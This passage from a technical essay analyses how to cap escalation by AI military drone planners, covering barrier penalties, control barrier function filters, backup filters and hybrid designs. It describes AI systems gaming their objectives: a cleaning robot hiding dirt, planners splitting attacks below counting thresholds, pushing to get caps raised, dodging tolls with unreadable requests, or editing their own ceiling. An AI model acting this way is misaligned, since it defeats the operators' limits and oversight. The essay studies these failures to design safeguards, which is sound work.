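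All these methods limit the average cost over many runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. If the cap is 100 actions per one-hour run, and the planner takes 90 actions in each of nine runs and 150 in the tenth, the average is 96. The training program records the policy as within the cap, even though the planner exceeded it by 50 actions in the tenth run. The average would also be 96 if the planner broke the cap in 95% of runs, taking 101 actions in each of those and one in each of the rest.

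A planner that maximises its score has a reason to behave like this. Suppose nine of every ten simulated hours offer 90 targets, the tenth offers 150, and each target is worth 6 points. If the planner attacks them all, the average gap is 4, so with a weight of 20 the penalty rises by 5 points per action, which is less than each attack is worth. The quiet hours keep the average below the cap even though the planner exceeds it in the busy hour, when the fighting is heaviest and a cap on escalation matters most.

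The average also depends on the mix of hours in the simulator. If half the hours in a real war had 150 targets, the same policy would average 120 actions.

Milosevic and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, object that an average cost doesn't show whether the current action is leading towards a future violation. They train a network to estimate that risk and use it to choose updates that both lower the risk and raise the reward. In a simulated emergency-braking task, their policy stayed within the limits from every starting point they evaluated and came within about 1% of the best possible performance. Their proof that an estimate of zero means no future violation covers only systems without randomness, so it doesn't apply to battles.

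For a count of actions, a simpler remedy is to apply the barrier to the count in each run and average the penalties afterwards. The planner must then observe how many actions it has taken, so that it can learn to slow down as the count rises. In the example, it would stop at 97 actions in the busy hour, because the 98th would add 8.1 points to the penalty and earn only 6.

Training runs will sometimes exceed 100 during exploration, so the designer needs the straight-line continuation, with a slope above the stake of 6 points. Even with this penalty, the planner has only learned to avoid a penalized outcome. It may still exceed the cap in situations unlike those in training, so a strict ceiling needs a backstop.

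### When the planner is a language model

A planner that searches for plans at run time calculates the penalty for every plan it considers. A language model writes its orders one word or word fragment at a time, using numerical weights fixed during training. If designers include a barrier penalty in that training, it affects the weights, but the model need not calculate the penalty when it later writes orders.

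Operators can double the barrier weight μ in a search-based planner by editing one number, and the planner will keep a larger gap starting with its next plan. With a language model, they would have to retrain, and an inspector could not find μ by examining the model's weights. The formula g = μ/θ is also less reliable for a language model, because the model has learned how to behave only at the stakes used in training. If those were all between 1 and 5 points, operators can only guess how it will behave at 50 points.

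Operators could describe the penalty in the model's instructions and tell the model the current count. The model might follow the instructions, but it might also miscalculate or prioritize another instruction. A more reliable arrangement would have the language model propose several plans and ordinary software score them, subtract the penalty and choose the best. The objective would then be explicit again, although the software could choose only among the plans the model proposed. None of the works named here tests this arrangement on a military planner.

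Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a log barrier to train a language model to be more helpful while keeping it harmless enough. People judge whether each response is acceptable, and the algorithm uses the share who say yes to estimate how far the model is from the harmlessness limit. To learn how to improve the model, the algorithm also tries slightly altered versions of it, which must be safe too. It therefore uses an estimate of the distance at the low end of the plausible range and takes smaller steps near the limit.

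In experiments, the model stayed within the limit throughout training. A method with an adjustable penalty weight repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best achievable reward. The guarantee requires a starting model already known to be safe. It again covers only average harmlessness, so individual responses can still be harmful.

The theory also scales poorly, because the bound on the number of human judgements includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of adjustable parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that fifth power is 10⁴⁵. Fewer judgements may be enough in practice, but the proof does not show this. A military planner would avoid part of the difficulty because software can count its actions exactly, without asking people to judge them.

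### A penalty against a gamed score

A limit on the count does not help if the planner finds a way to raise its score that isn't counted. Osei (2026) studied this problem on a very small scale in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which contain dirt. It earns a point for every square where a cheap sensor detects no dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, as its designer intends, but it can also hide dirt under a rug or pick it up and never deliver it.

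The robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin when it was trained on the sensor's score alone. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, and its final sensor score was again 23. By Osei's count, it was still carrying a third patch at the end, so the penalty removed the covering exploit but not the carrying one.

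The penalty did not achieve this alone, because the retrained robot also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, these recordings dropped out of the training data partway through, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. The study used only one fixed layout, and it tested a constant penalty rather than a barrier.

The study's more general result is that, in every episode, the rise in the sensor's score equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of times the robot exploited the sensor. If a hard cap stopped the robot after K exploits, the number of patches delivered would be at most K below the rise in the score in every episode. A limit on the average would not guarantee this. Osei did not run a version with this cap.

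The identity holds only because Osei built the grid and knew every way to fool the sensor. The designer of a military planner will not have a complete list of the ways to fool its sensors. If the planner learns to split its attacks so that each falls below the counting threshold, its recorded cost is zero, and neither a penalty nor a hard cap on that cost will restrain it.

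## Enforcing the ceiling at run time with a control barrier function

Training can make a planner likely to respect its cap, but a strict ceiling has to hold even if the planner has learned the wrong thing. A *safety filter* can enforce the ceiling by checking every order before it reaches the drones and blocking or changing any that would break the limit. The simplest version is the counter on the radio link described earlier, which lets the planner work at full speed until its allowance runs out. A filter built on a control barrier function instead slows the planner down as it nears the ceiling.

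Engineers developed these filters for machines such as cars and walking robots. None of the works named here uses one to limit how many actions a military planner takes, so the military examples below are illustrative calculations.

### Staying inside the safe set

Control engineers describe a system by its *state*, x, which lists the quantities that matter, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A function h assigns a number to each state, and the *safe set* is all states where h(x) ≥ 0. For a cap of 100 actions an hour, x can be the number of actions in the past hour and h(x) can be 100 − x, which is zero at the cap and negative above it.

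The safe set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves it. A filter enforces the cap if it makes the safe set forward invariant no matter what orders the planner proposes.

The theory dates from the 1940s, when, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), Nagumo proved that the safe set of a smooth system without inputs is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the set's edge. A filter that applied this condition to the attack count would do nothing until the count reached 100 and then block the next attack, just as a bare cap would. Later methods required that h never fall anywhere in the safe set. This would be far too strict for a planner, because every attack reduces h, so the filter would block the first one.

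*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proposed a condition between these extremes. The condition allows h to fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge.

### Infinite at the edge or zero at the edge

The 2016 paper describes two kinds of barrier function. A *reciprocal* barrier function, B, tends to infinity at the edge of the safe set, like a barrier penalty. One example is B = 1/h. The filter limits how fast B may grow:

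Ḃ ≤ γ/B,

where the dot means the rate of change over time and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor in the previous section.) Far from the edge, B is small and may grow quickly. Near the edge, B is large and may hardly grow at all, so it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

A *zeroing* barrier function is zero at the edge, so h itself can serve as one. The condition is

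ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h does. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, which gives ḣ ≥ −γh.

Ames and colleagues introduced the zeroing barrier function because unbounded values may be undesirable in real-time and embedded systems. A small onboard computer can store only numbers of limited size. A salvo that jumps past the cap also makes 1/h negative, which gave the planner a bonus at 101 actions in an earlier example.

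Ames and colleagues add in their 2019 overview that a zeroing barrier function remains well defined outside the safe set. Since h is negative there, −γh is positive and the condition requires h to rise. If noise pushes a robot out of the safe set, the filter steers it back.

A planner can't withdraw attacks, so it can only partly recover in this way. If commanders lower the cap below the number of actions already taken, no order can raise the gap. Unlike the barrier penalty in the earlier example, the filter still gives a definite result. It blocks every order until enough old actions drop out of the rolling hour.

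### How fast the gap may close

The zeroing condition sets a minimum for the gap at every future moment. To see this, multiply h by e^(γt) and take the rate of change:

d/dt [e^(γt)·h(t)] = e^(γt)·(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The bracket ḣ + γh cannot be negative, because the condition says that ḣ ≥ −γh. The product e^(γt)·h(t) therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), and dividing by e^(γt) gives

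h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

The right-hand side shrinks over time but never reaches zero. If the gap starts at 100 actions and γ is 0.2 per minute, at least 13.5 actions remain after ten minutes. After an hour the minimum falls to 0.0006 of an action, so the condition guarantees almost no lasting margin.

The reciprocal function B = 1/h produces a slower approach. Its condition is equivalent to ḣ ≥ −γh³, and the 2016 paper derives

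h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²).

If h is the unused fraction of the allowance and starts at 1, and γ is again 0.2, then at least 45% of the allowance remains after ten minutes and at least 20% after an hour. A designer who wants this slower approach to the ceiling without infinite values can use the zeroing condition with α(h) = γh³.

### Changing an order as little as possible

The barrier condition usually permits many actions, and the filter has to pick one. The standard method is to pick the permitted action closest to the one the planner proposed. If k is the proposed action and u is the one that goes out, the filter solves

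minimise ½(u − k)² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ depends on u. This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the condition is linear in u. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged.

Adaptive cruise control shows how this works. The driver sets a speed, and the filter must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The 2019 overview uses h = D − τv, where D is the distance, v is the speed and τ is the minimum time between the two cars. At 20 metres per second with a τ of two seconds, h reaches zero at a distance of 40 metres. The program must keep the safe distance, but it can depart from the driver's set speed and incur a penalty. The car therefore slows down behind a slower car and accelerates again when the lane clears.

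Computers can solve small programs of this kind very quickly. The 2016 paper reports that related controllers ran on a walking robot and on scale-model cars, updating 200 to 1,000 times a second. With only one condition, no solver is needed. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, derived an explicit formula for the smallest action that meets a single barrier condition. For a cap on attacks, the closest permitted action is even simpler:

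u = the smaller of k and γ·g,

where k is now the proposed number of attacks per minute and g is the gap. This simplicity matters for the outsider who must check the ceiling, since the filter only has to keep a count, multiply two numbers and compare the result with the request.

The smallest change to the orders may not preserve the most military value. Suppose three groups of drones request 30, 10 and 5 attacks when the combined allowance is 20. The program minimises the sum of the squared cuts, so it subtracts 10 from each request, or the whole request if that is smaller. The first group gets all 20 attacks and the others get none, even if the third group had the most urgent targets. The second group could get 10 attacks by inflating its request to 30. It would be better for the filter to report the total allowance and let the planner decide which of its orders to send. The filter would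 still block anything above the total.

### One-fifth of what is left

The derivation above assumes that h changes smoothly, but a count of attacks changes in jumps. For a filter that works in steps, the corresponding condition is

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(this step), with γ between 0 and 1.

Each step may therefore use at most a fraction γ of the remaining allowance. After n steps, the remaining allowance is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its original size, which is positive for every n.

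Suppose each step lasts one minute and γ is 0.2. In the first minute the planner may take 20 actions, which leaves 80. In the second it may take 16, which leaves 64. One-fifth of 64 is 12.8, which the filter rounds down to 12 because the planner can't take part of an action. If the planner always uses its full allowance, the sequence is 20, 16, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, followed by 1 in each of the next five minutes. After these 17 steps the planner has taken 96 actions and the gap is 4. One-fifth of 4 rounds down to zero, so the filter allows no more actions until the oldest ones leave the rolling hour.

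That happens after 60 minutes, when the 20 actions from the first minute drop out of the count. The gap rises to 24, and the filter allows 4 actions. Over the next few minutes the allowance climbs to 8, then falls again. The filter smooths out the initial burst, so an eager planner never takes more than 8 actions a minute in the second hour.

The filter's main benefit is slowing escalation. Under a bare cap, the planner could take all 100 actions in the first minute, but with the filter it can take at most 36 in the first two minutes and 66 in the first five. In the flash-war example, a single reply grew to about 130 actions after two minutes. A filter on one side would limit that side to 36 in that time, giving commanders a few minutes to notice and step in.

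The pace that γ allows depends on the length of the step. If steps last ten seconds and γ stays at 0.2, the planner can take all 96 actions in under three minutes. To keep the original pace with ten-second steps, the designer must reduce γ to about 0.037. Rounding then stops the planner earlier, at 73 actions, because the gap to the ceiling is down to 27 and 0.037 of that is less than one action.

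Limiting the running total instead would avoid the rounding loss. After n one-minute steps, the planner could have taken up to 100·(1 − 0.8ⁿ) actions, rounded down, which reaches 99 after 21 minutes. But the planner could then save up unused actions and, after ten minutes without acting, launch 89 attacks at once, which is the kind of burst the filter is meant to prevent.

### Bunching moves to each step

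The filter adds no penalty to the planner's objective, so a planner gains nothing by staying below its allowance. If each action is worth even 0.01 points and there are enough targets, the planner takes 20 actions in the first minute, 16 in the second and so on. The logged count then equals the allowance in every minute, and every busy first hour ends with 96 actions. The filter has moved the cluster of hourly counts from 100 to 96 and created a new cluster at each minute's allowance.

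The filter can also encourage haste, because the planner can't carry unused allowance from one minute to the next. Suppose the planner forecasts a five-minute engagement. It can take 66 actions if it starts at once, but only 58 if it spends the first minute watching. In a short crisis, this is a reason to attack before the situation is clear. The effect disappears in a long engagement, because the planner will reach 96 actions either way.

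A smaller γ lowers the allowances but does not reduce the planner's incentive to use them. The planner will stay below them only if its objective favors doing so, for example through a graded cost.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the filter having an accurate model of the system. Xu and colleagues studied disturbances that make the model slightly wrong. If the disturbance falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, the system stays inside. If a small disturbance persists, the filter can guarantee only that the system stays within a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the size of the disturbance.

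For a planner, the most likely disturbance is a faulty count. If the counter misses one launch in ten, the filter stops the planner at 96 recorded actions, but the true number is about 107. The result for persistent disturbances also assumes that the system can counteract them. An allied force might add one attack a minute to the combined total through orders the filter can't block. Once the planner's own allowance reaches zero, the filter can do nothing more, and the total keeps rising until old actions drop out of the count. Operators should therefore lower the cap in advance by the largest number of outside attacks they expect.

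#### Delays

A filter that receives the count late will allow too many actions. In the example with one-minute steps, a one-minute delay makes the eager planner stop at 97 instead of 96. A two-minute delay takes it to 102, and a three-minute delay takes it to 120. With a three-minute delay, the filter allows 20 actions in each of the first four minutes because it is still using the original gap of 100.

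The filter can fix this by counting orders as it releases them instead of waiting for the drones to report. This works if a single filter handles all the orders. If several groups have their own filters but share one allowance, each filter again depends on messages from the others, so it is safer to give each group a fixed share.

The filter's calculation can also be late. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, note that a solver in an aircraft's control system may fail to produce an answer before the next update. They derived explicit formulas for the solutions of optimization programs with any number of conditions. Each formula is valid while the same conditions restrict the action, so the filter needs to call the solver only when that set of conditions changes. A military filter would also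 need a default for when no answer arrives, and the only default that protects the cap is to block the order.

#### Effects that lag the command

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second needs 90 metres to stop. If the filter first intervenes when the car is 10 metres from an obstacle, no permitted action can prevent a collision. The set of states that look acceptable is therefore larger than the set from which the system can stay safe.

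The 2019 overview describes a way to find a smaller safe set. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible, and predicts the path the system would follow if it started the manoeuvre now. The value of h is the smallest safety margin along that path. If h is positive, the manoeuvre would work.

The planner has the same problem if the cap applies to strikes that have landed and each drone takes ten minutes to reach its target. For the first ten minutes the count stays at zero and the gap at 100. The filter allows 20 orders a minute, and 200 drones are in the air before the first one strikes. The evasive manoeuvre here is to hold fire. If the planner stopped issuing orders now, the final count would be the strikes that have landed plus all the drones in flight, so h should be

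100 − (strikes landed) − (drones in flight).

This is the same as counting orders when they go out. If operators can recall drones, the filter could leave drones still within recall range out of the count, but the ceiling would then depend on the radio link working when a recall is needed.

Lag also complicates the barrier condition. A brake changes a car's speed immediately but its position only gradually. If h depends only on position, the current braking force does not appear in ḣ, so the filter cannot satisfy the condition by adjusting the brakes. The 2019 overview handles this by also placing conditions on higher rates of change, such as how fast ḣ itself changes, with constants that must suit the system's starting state. The 2016 paper gives its own construction for this case but notes that it may fail when the available actions are limited, and leaves that problem open.

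#### Conditions that conflict

With several limits, the filter must find an action that meets all the conditions, and such an action may not exist. Engineers sometimes merge the conditions into a single barrier function. Mestres and colleagues point out that this can shrink the safe set unnecessarily and still does not guarantee that a solution exists.

Upper limits on attacks don't conflict, because zero attacks always satisfies all of them. A filter that enforces five-minute, hourly and daily caps can allow the smallest number of attacks remaining under any of the three. A conflict can arise when the filter must also enforce a minimum. Suppose the hourly cap leaves room for two more actions, but another rule requires the planner to intercept at least five incoming missiles. No number of actions meets both conditions, so the filter's designer must decide in advance which rule takes priority.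 The designer can avoid the conflict by leaving minimums to the planner or giving interceptions their own cap.

### Stuck at the edge

A filter that keeps a system safe can also stop it from doing its job. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that the standard quadratic program can create resting points on the edge of the safe set. Some of these points are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push.

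Their example is a simulated robot that must reach a goal on the far side of a circular obstacle. The obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre is 3 units directly above the goal. The program tries to reduce a cost, V, that is zero at the goal:

V = 3·(sideways distance)² + 0.5·(vertical distance)².

The robot stops at the top of the obstacle, 4.5 units above the goal, where the cost is about 10.1. Moving down would reduce the cost, but the filter forbids it because the obstacle is in the way. To get past, the robot would have to move around the side, but 30 degrees around the circle the cost is about 10.9, because the sideways term rises faster than the vertical term falls. The robot can get stuck even if it starts far from the obstacle.

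In general, a resting point of this kind is stable if the cost curves more sharply there than the edge of the safe set does. Reis and colleagues proposed rotating the cost function as the robot nears the edge, so that the downhill direction no longer points straight at the obstacle. They proved that, under certain conditions, this removes the resting points on the edge, and in their simulations the robot reached the goal from every starting point shown.

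For a simple cap on attacks, there is no way around the limit, so stopping near it is the intended result. But under a limit on area, a group of drones whose direct route to a radar crosses a protected zone could hover at the zone's edge instead of going around it. There the group would be an easy target, and a small navigation error would take it inside. The log would also show the group as another case of bunching, although the filter, not the value of being near the zone, would have caused it.

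### Filters with a backup plan

A barrier function is often hard to find for a complicated system with limited actions. An alternative is to give the filter a *backup policy*, a simple manoeuvre known to lead to safety. The filter lets the planner act as long as the backup would still work afterwards.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters. Backup CBF finds the states from which the backup would succeed if it started immediately, and solves a quadratic program to keep the system in those states. Model Predictive Shielding simulates the planner's choice for one update interval, followed by the backup. If the simulated path is safe, the planner proceeds. Otherwise the backup takes over. Gatekeeper runs the same test for many possible switching times and lets the planner continue if any of them passes. The paper proves that gatekeeper accepts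 the planner's choice in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does.

Three simulations compared the filters. One mapped the states in which each filter leaves the controller's command unchanged, and the other two measured how the filters performed on a task. In the hallway task, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup was to move into a side pocket. In the motorway task, a car drove near another vehicle. The table shows how often each filter left the controller's command unchanged, averaged over five trials.

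| Filter | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal, but with gatekeeper it retreated there once and then continued. There were few trials, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper. All three filters depend on an accurate model and a good backup, and gatekeeper loses its advantage if it looks only a short time ahead.

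The ranking favors filters that intervene least often, but a commander may not want that in a limit on escalation. If the backup policy is holding fire, Model Predictive Shielding would allow any batch of attacks that keeps the total at or below 100. The planner could launch all 100 in the first minute, just as it could with only a cap. To slow the planner down, the filter also needs a barrier condition's shrinking allowance or a separate limit over a shorter period.

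Holding fire is also a weaker backup than a side pocket because it doesn't protect a force under attack. It always keeps the count from rising, so the filter can guarantee that the planner stays within its cap, but not that the force survives.

### Filters on a language model's orders

Control barrier functions can also restrict a planner built on a language model, because the filter needs only the planner's orders as input. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reviews systems in which language models help control machines. Du and Chan favour an arrangement in which the model sets goals and other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller handles the fast physical control. A safety filter adjusts or overrides the model's commands before they reach the machine.

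Du and Chan treat the model's faults like familiar faults in a control network. The model's response time is a delay, and a failed request is a lost message, after which the controller keeps using the last settings it received. A plausible but wrong answer is a disturbance of limited size. If the rest of the system can tolerate disturbances of that size, it should remain stable, though they present this as a proof template, not a theorem. They conclude that guarantees weaken as the model is tied more closely to the fast control loop, and are weakest where the model issues the low-level commands itself.

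A cap on attacks works however large the model's errors are. If the model mistakenly orders 5,000 attacks in a minute and the remaining allowance is 20, the filter passes 20, but it cannot check whether those 20 targets are sensible. In some of the systems Du and Chan describe, the supervisor can also set the constraints themselves. For a hard limit, the designer must prevent the model from editing the cap, the counter and γ, because otherwise it could raise its own ceiling.

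Another approach, *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), applies barrier functions inside the language model. It trains small networks to separate safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes, and treats each network's output as h. When the activations move into the unsafe region, a formula shifts them back with the smallest change that meets the barrier condition. In tests on four model families and ten types of attack, the method substantially reduced the number of attacks that produced harmful answers.

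The control barrier function's guarantee holds only if the trained networks have learned the intended meaning of "unsafe". They learn it from labelled examples, and if the ceiling is 100 attacks, the order for the 101st may look just like the order for the first. A filter outside the model can enforce the ceiling by counting the orders.

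## Joining a graded cost to a hard backstop

A hybrid design combines the filter's hard limit with the restraint of a graded cost. But it has more settings to get wrong and more parts to inspect than either one alone, so it is worth using only if it is clearly better than the simpler designs.

### What the simpler designs do well

A cap alone, such as no more than 100 attacks in any hour, is a rule that an officer can state in one sentence and an adversary can understand. It stays in force when engineers rescore the targets, retrain the planner or replace it, so an inspector who has checked the counter doesn't have to start again after each update. If operators don't want the planner to reach 100, they can lower the cap to 80, which leaves as much room for miscounts as a penalty that stops the planner at 80, without the mathematics a penalty requires.

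A graded cost alone has no abrupt cutoff. A planner capped at 100 actions can't take another even to destroy a missile battery that is about to fire on a city, but a planner with a graded cost takes it if destroying the battery is valuable enough. Errors in the settings also do less damage under a graded cost. If the operators chose a limit of 100 and should have chosen 110, a cap rules out the last ten actions however valuable they are, while a graded cost rules out only the less valuable ones.

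The hybrid allows the planner this discretion only below the limit. That discretion is the hybrid's only advantage over a lower cap, and its value depends on how accurately the planner estimates what its targets are worth. A lower cap is the better choice for operators who don't trust those estimates.

### Prices, quantities and mixtures

Governments face a similar choice with pollution, where they can charge for each tonne or cap the total. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares how well the two work when the regulator must set the rule before it knows what compliance will cost.

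His reasoning also applies to a planner whose operators don't know how busy the next hour will be. Suppose the first attack in a quiet hour is worth 1 point, the first in a busy hour is worth 2, and each further attack is worth 0.01 less than the one before. If every attack also does 0.5 points of harm, the right totals are 50 attacks in the quiet hour and 150 in the busy one. A flat penalty of 0.5 points per attack produces both totals, but no single cap can.

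Suppose the first 80 attacks do no harm and each later one does 5 points of harm. The right total is then 80 in both hours, and a cap of 80 achieves it. A flat charge per attack would have to be 1.2 points to stop the planner at 80 in the busy hour, but that charge would prevent every attack in the quiet hour.

Weitzman derived a general formula for straight-line cases like the first. Let b be the rate at which the value of the next action falls, d the rate at which its harm rises, and σ² the variance of the unknown starting value. The expected advantage of a charge over an order to take a fixed number of actions is

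σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

In the first example, σ is 0.5, b is 0.01 and d is zero, so the charge is worth 12.5 points an hour more than an order to take exactly 100 actions. The order is worth more when harm rises faster than value falls.

A cap makes sense if an adversary treats a particular number of attacks as the start of a general offensive, but the operators don't know that number. If it could be anywhere between 80 and 140, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, which favours a graded cost.

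Marc Roberts and Michael Spence combined a pollution charge with a cap in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). Under their scheme, firms hold tradable licences to pollute, receive a subsidy for each licence they don't use and pay a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond their licences. The scheme is a pure cap when there is no subsidy and the penalty is infinite, and a pure charge when the subsidy equals the penalty, so the best mixture can't do worse than either. For a planner, awarding 0.3 points for each unused action has the same effect as deducting 0.3 points for each action taken, so the subsidy corresponds to the graded cost and the infinite penalty to the backstop.

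### Where the analogy breaks down

A factory owner who ignores a pollution charge loses money that has other uses, whereas a planner that ignores a penalty loses only points. The penalty works because the designer wrote software that maximises a total score, and a fault in that software can remove the penalty altogether.

A regulator can't decide what a factory's products are worth, but a planner's designer sets the scores for its objectives and can therefore cap them. However, the people who set the penalty may share a chain of command with those who want more attacks, and a commander can weaken the penalty by raising the scores.

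Some of Weitzman's uncertainty remains. The designer can't know in advance how many targets will appear in a given hour or how likely each strike is to succeed, and the planner will have better information about both.

Proposals to insure AI agents come closer to a planner with a backstop. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assigns each action with outside consequences a toll that reflects its risk. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) adds a gate that allows an action only if the toll fits within what remains of a fixed reserve budget, and otherwise substitutes a safe default or refers the action to a person. The toll acts as a price and the budget as a hard limit. A business pays real money for its agent's actions, though, so the toll also affects which agent it deploys.

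### Setting up the hybrid

In the running example, the cap is 100 actions in any rolling hour, and an ordinary target is worth 1 point. The operators first set the largest stake the planner may act on, say 10 points. An action's stake includes the value of later attacks it makes possible, and the software treats any stake above 10 as 10.

Next they choose where the graded cost starts. A cost that starts with the first action discourages attacks on minor targets even in a quiet hour, so they let it start at 60 actions, where the gap is 40. If they simply switched on a log barrier there with a weight of 60, its slope would jump from zero to 1.5 points per action, and every planner with a stake below 1.5 would bunch at 60. To avoid this kink, they subtract the starting slope. With g₀ for the gap at which the cost starts, the penalty for smaller gaps is

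C = μ·[ln(g₀/g) − (g₀ − g)/g₀],

and its slope, μ·(1/g − 1/g₀), rises smoothly from zero.

The weight follows from the largest stake. If the operators want even a 10-point stake to leave a gap of at least 5, the slope must reach 10 at that gap:

μ = 10 / (1/5 − 1/40) ≈ 57.

They round this up to 60. The planner then stops at 76 actions with a stake of 1 and at 95 with a stake of 10.

Below a gap of 4, the penalty continues as a straight line, so it stays finite when the planner's count is uncertain. The slope there is 13.5 points per action, about a third above the largest permitted stake. This margin gives some protection if the planner undervalues the penalty or overvalues its targets.

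The five actions between the planner and the backstop allow for salvos and for small differences between their counts. They may not help if both rely on the same faulty counter. A second margin, above the cap, allows for that error. In the earlier example, the dangerous level was 120 attacks and the cap could be as high as 105, so a cap of 100 leaves room for five launches that the counter misses.

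### The three designs compared

The table applies these settings to an hour with 200 targets of equal value. The first six rows give the number of actions the planner takes. The graded cost is the same with and without the backstop.

| Situation | Cap alone | Graded cost alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 0.25 | 100 | 66 | 66 |
| Stake of 1 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Stake of 10 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
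| Stake of 50, because the ceiling on stakes failed | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Penalty missing after a faulty update | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Stake of 1, and the counter misses one launch in 20 | 105 | 80 | 80 |
| What an outsider must check to be sure of the ceiling | Counter and block | Planner, scores and penalty | Counter and block |

In every row, the hybrid's number matches the lower of the other two, as expected, since each part can only reduce the number of actions.

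The table doesn't show whether a hybrid is better than a cap of 80. Suppose 15 urgent targets worth 10 points each appear in the last ten minutes of a busy hour. Under a cap of 80, a planner that doesn't look ahead has already reached its limit on ordinary targets. The hybrid planner has stopped at 76, then attacks all 15 and finishes at 91. If the urgent targets are decoys, the lower cap gives the better result.

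### When the backstop acts

The backstop can block the order, pause the whole system or hand the decision to a person. These responses affect what the planner gains by reaching the limit if the planner looks ahead or has learned in training what happens there.

When an order is blocked, the planner loses only that order. If its stake is above 13.5, the planner will take a new action as soon as an old one leaves the rolling hour, and it will stay at 100 actions until it runs out of targets.

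A ten-minute pause prevents this and gives commanders time to examine the situation. At an average of 100 actions an hour, the planner loses about 17 actions during the pause, or 17 points at a stake of 1. The pause therefore creates a notch, and if the planner foresees the pause, it will stop at exactly 100 actions to avoid it. An enemy could also provoke a pause with decoys and then attack.

Handing the decision to a person is the most flexible response, but it can reward the planner for reaching the limit. Suppose an officer usually responds by raising the cap to 150. At 95 actions the planner's penalty is 72 points. Raising the cap widens the gap to 55, and because the penalty only starts at a gap of 40, it disappears entirely. A planner that has learned this will keep acting through the steepest part of the penalty curve to get the cap raised.

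The operators can stop the refund by fixing the penalty for each action when the planner takes it. They should also let officers authorise a new batch at any count, so that reaching the cap doesn't make an extension more likely. The best default here is to block the order and alert an officer, because this holds the ceiling without creating a new notch.

### The price of a handover

A planner may also gain by sending actions to a person instead of ordering them itself. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses this problem for a business that pays a toll on each of its AI agent's risky actions. Some of the agent's requests are too badly formed for the gate to read. If the contract treats these requests as harmless, the business pays no toll on them, and an unreliable agent can be cheaper to run than a reliable one.

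Chen's remedy is to send each failed request to a person and charge an escalation fee. A successful action earns its value V minus the toll T, while a failed one costs the business F, its own loss from the delay, plus the fee. Failure pays no better than success if

fee ≥ T − V − F.

In Chen's data, Kimi-K2.5 produced unreadable requests in all six runs of a pilot and about 36% of the time in a larger experiment. Three other models produced none. The average toll was about $7,130. In an example where Chen assumed that V was $1,350 and F was $500, the fee would have to be at least about $5,280. However, the toll was about five times the loss that a harmful action caused. If the toll had been close to that loss, the business in the example would have had no reason to prefer failures.

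The same incentive can arise under a graded cost. After 95 actions, ordering one more attack would add 11.9 points to the planner's penalty, so it does not attack a target worth 10 points. If it instead sends an unreadable order, and an officer carries out half of such orders by hand, it gains 5 points on average and incurs no penalty. Chen shows that a penalty equal to the average per action is normally enough to remove this incentive, but the average is too low when the penalty rises towards a limit. Here, the first 95 actions added an average of only 0.76 points each. The operators should therefore add the officer's attack to the planner's count and penalise it at the current rate.

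In Chen's worked example, a business can also cluster at the threshold where charges begin. The contract charges nothing on the first $100 of refunds from each account and 50% on anything above that. A business that splits $1,000 of refunds equally among ten accounts has exactly $100 on each and pays nothing. Chen's solution combines the accounts and charges 50% of the total, or $500. Combining them under the original formula would bring in $450, and removing the free allowance adds the other $50.

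The hybrid above also applies no penalty to the first 60 actions, so three groups with separate counters could take 180 unpenalized actions between them. The operators therefore need the earlier remedies for splitting here too.

### What planners learn behind a filter

If designers train the planner with the backstop switched on, it never carries out a 101st action. That is useful when training uses real equipment, but the planner may come to depend on the backstop to correct it.

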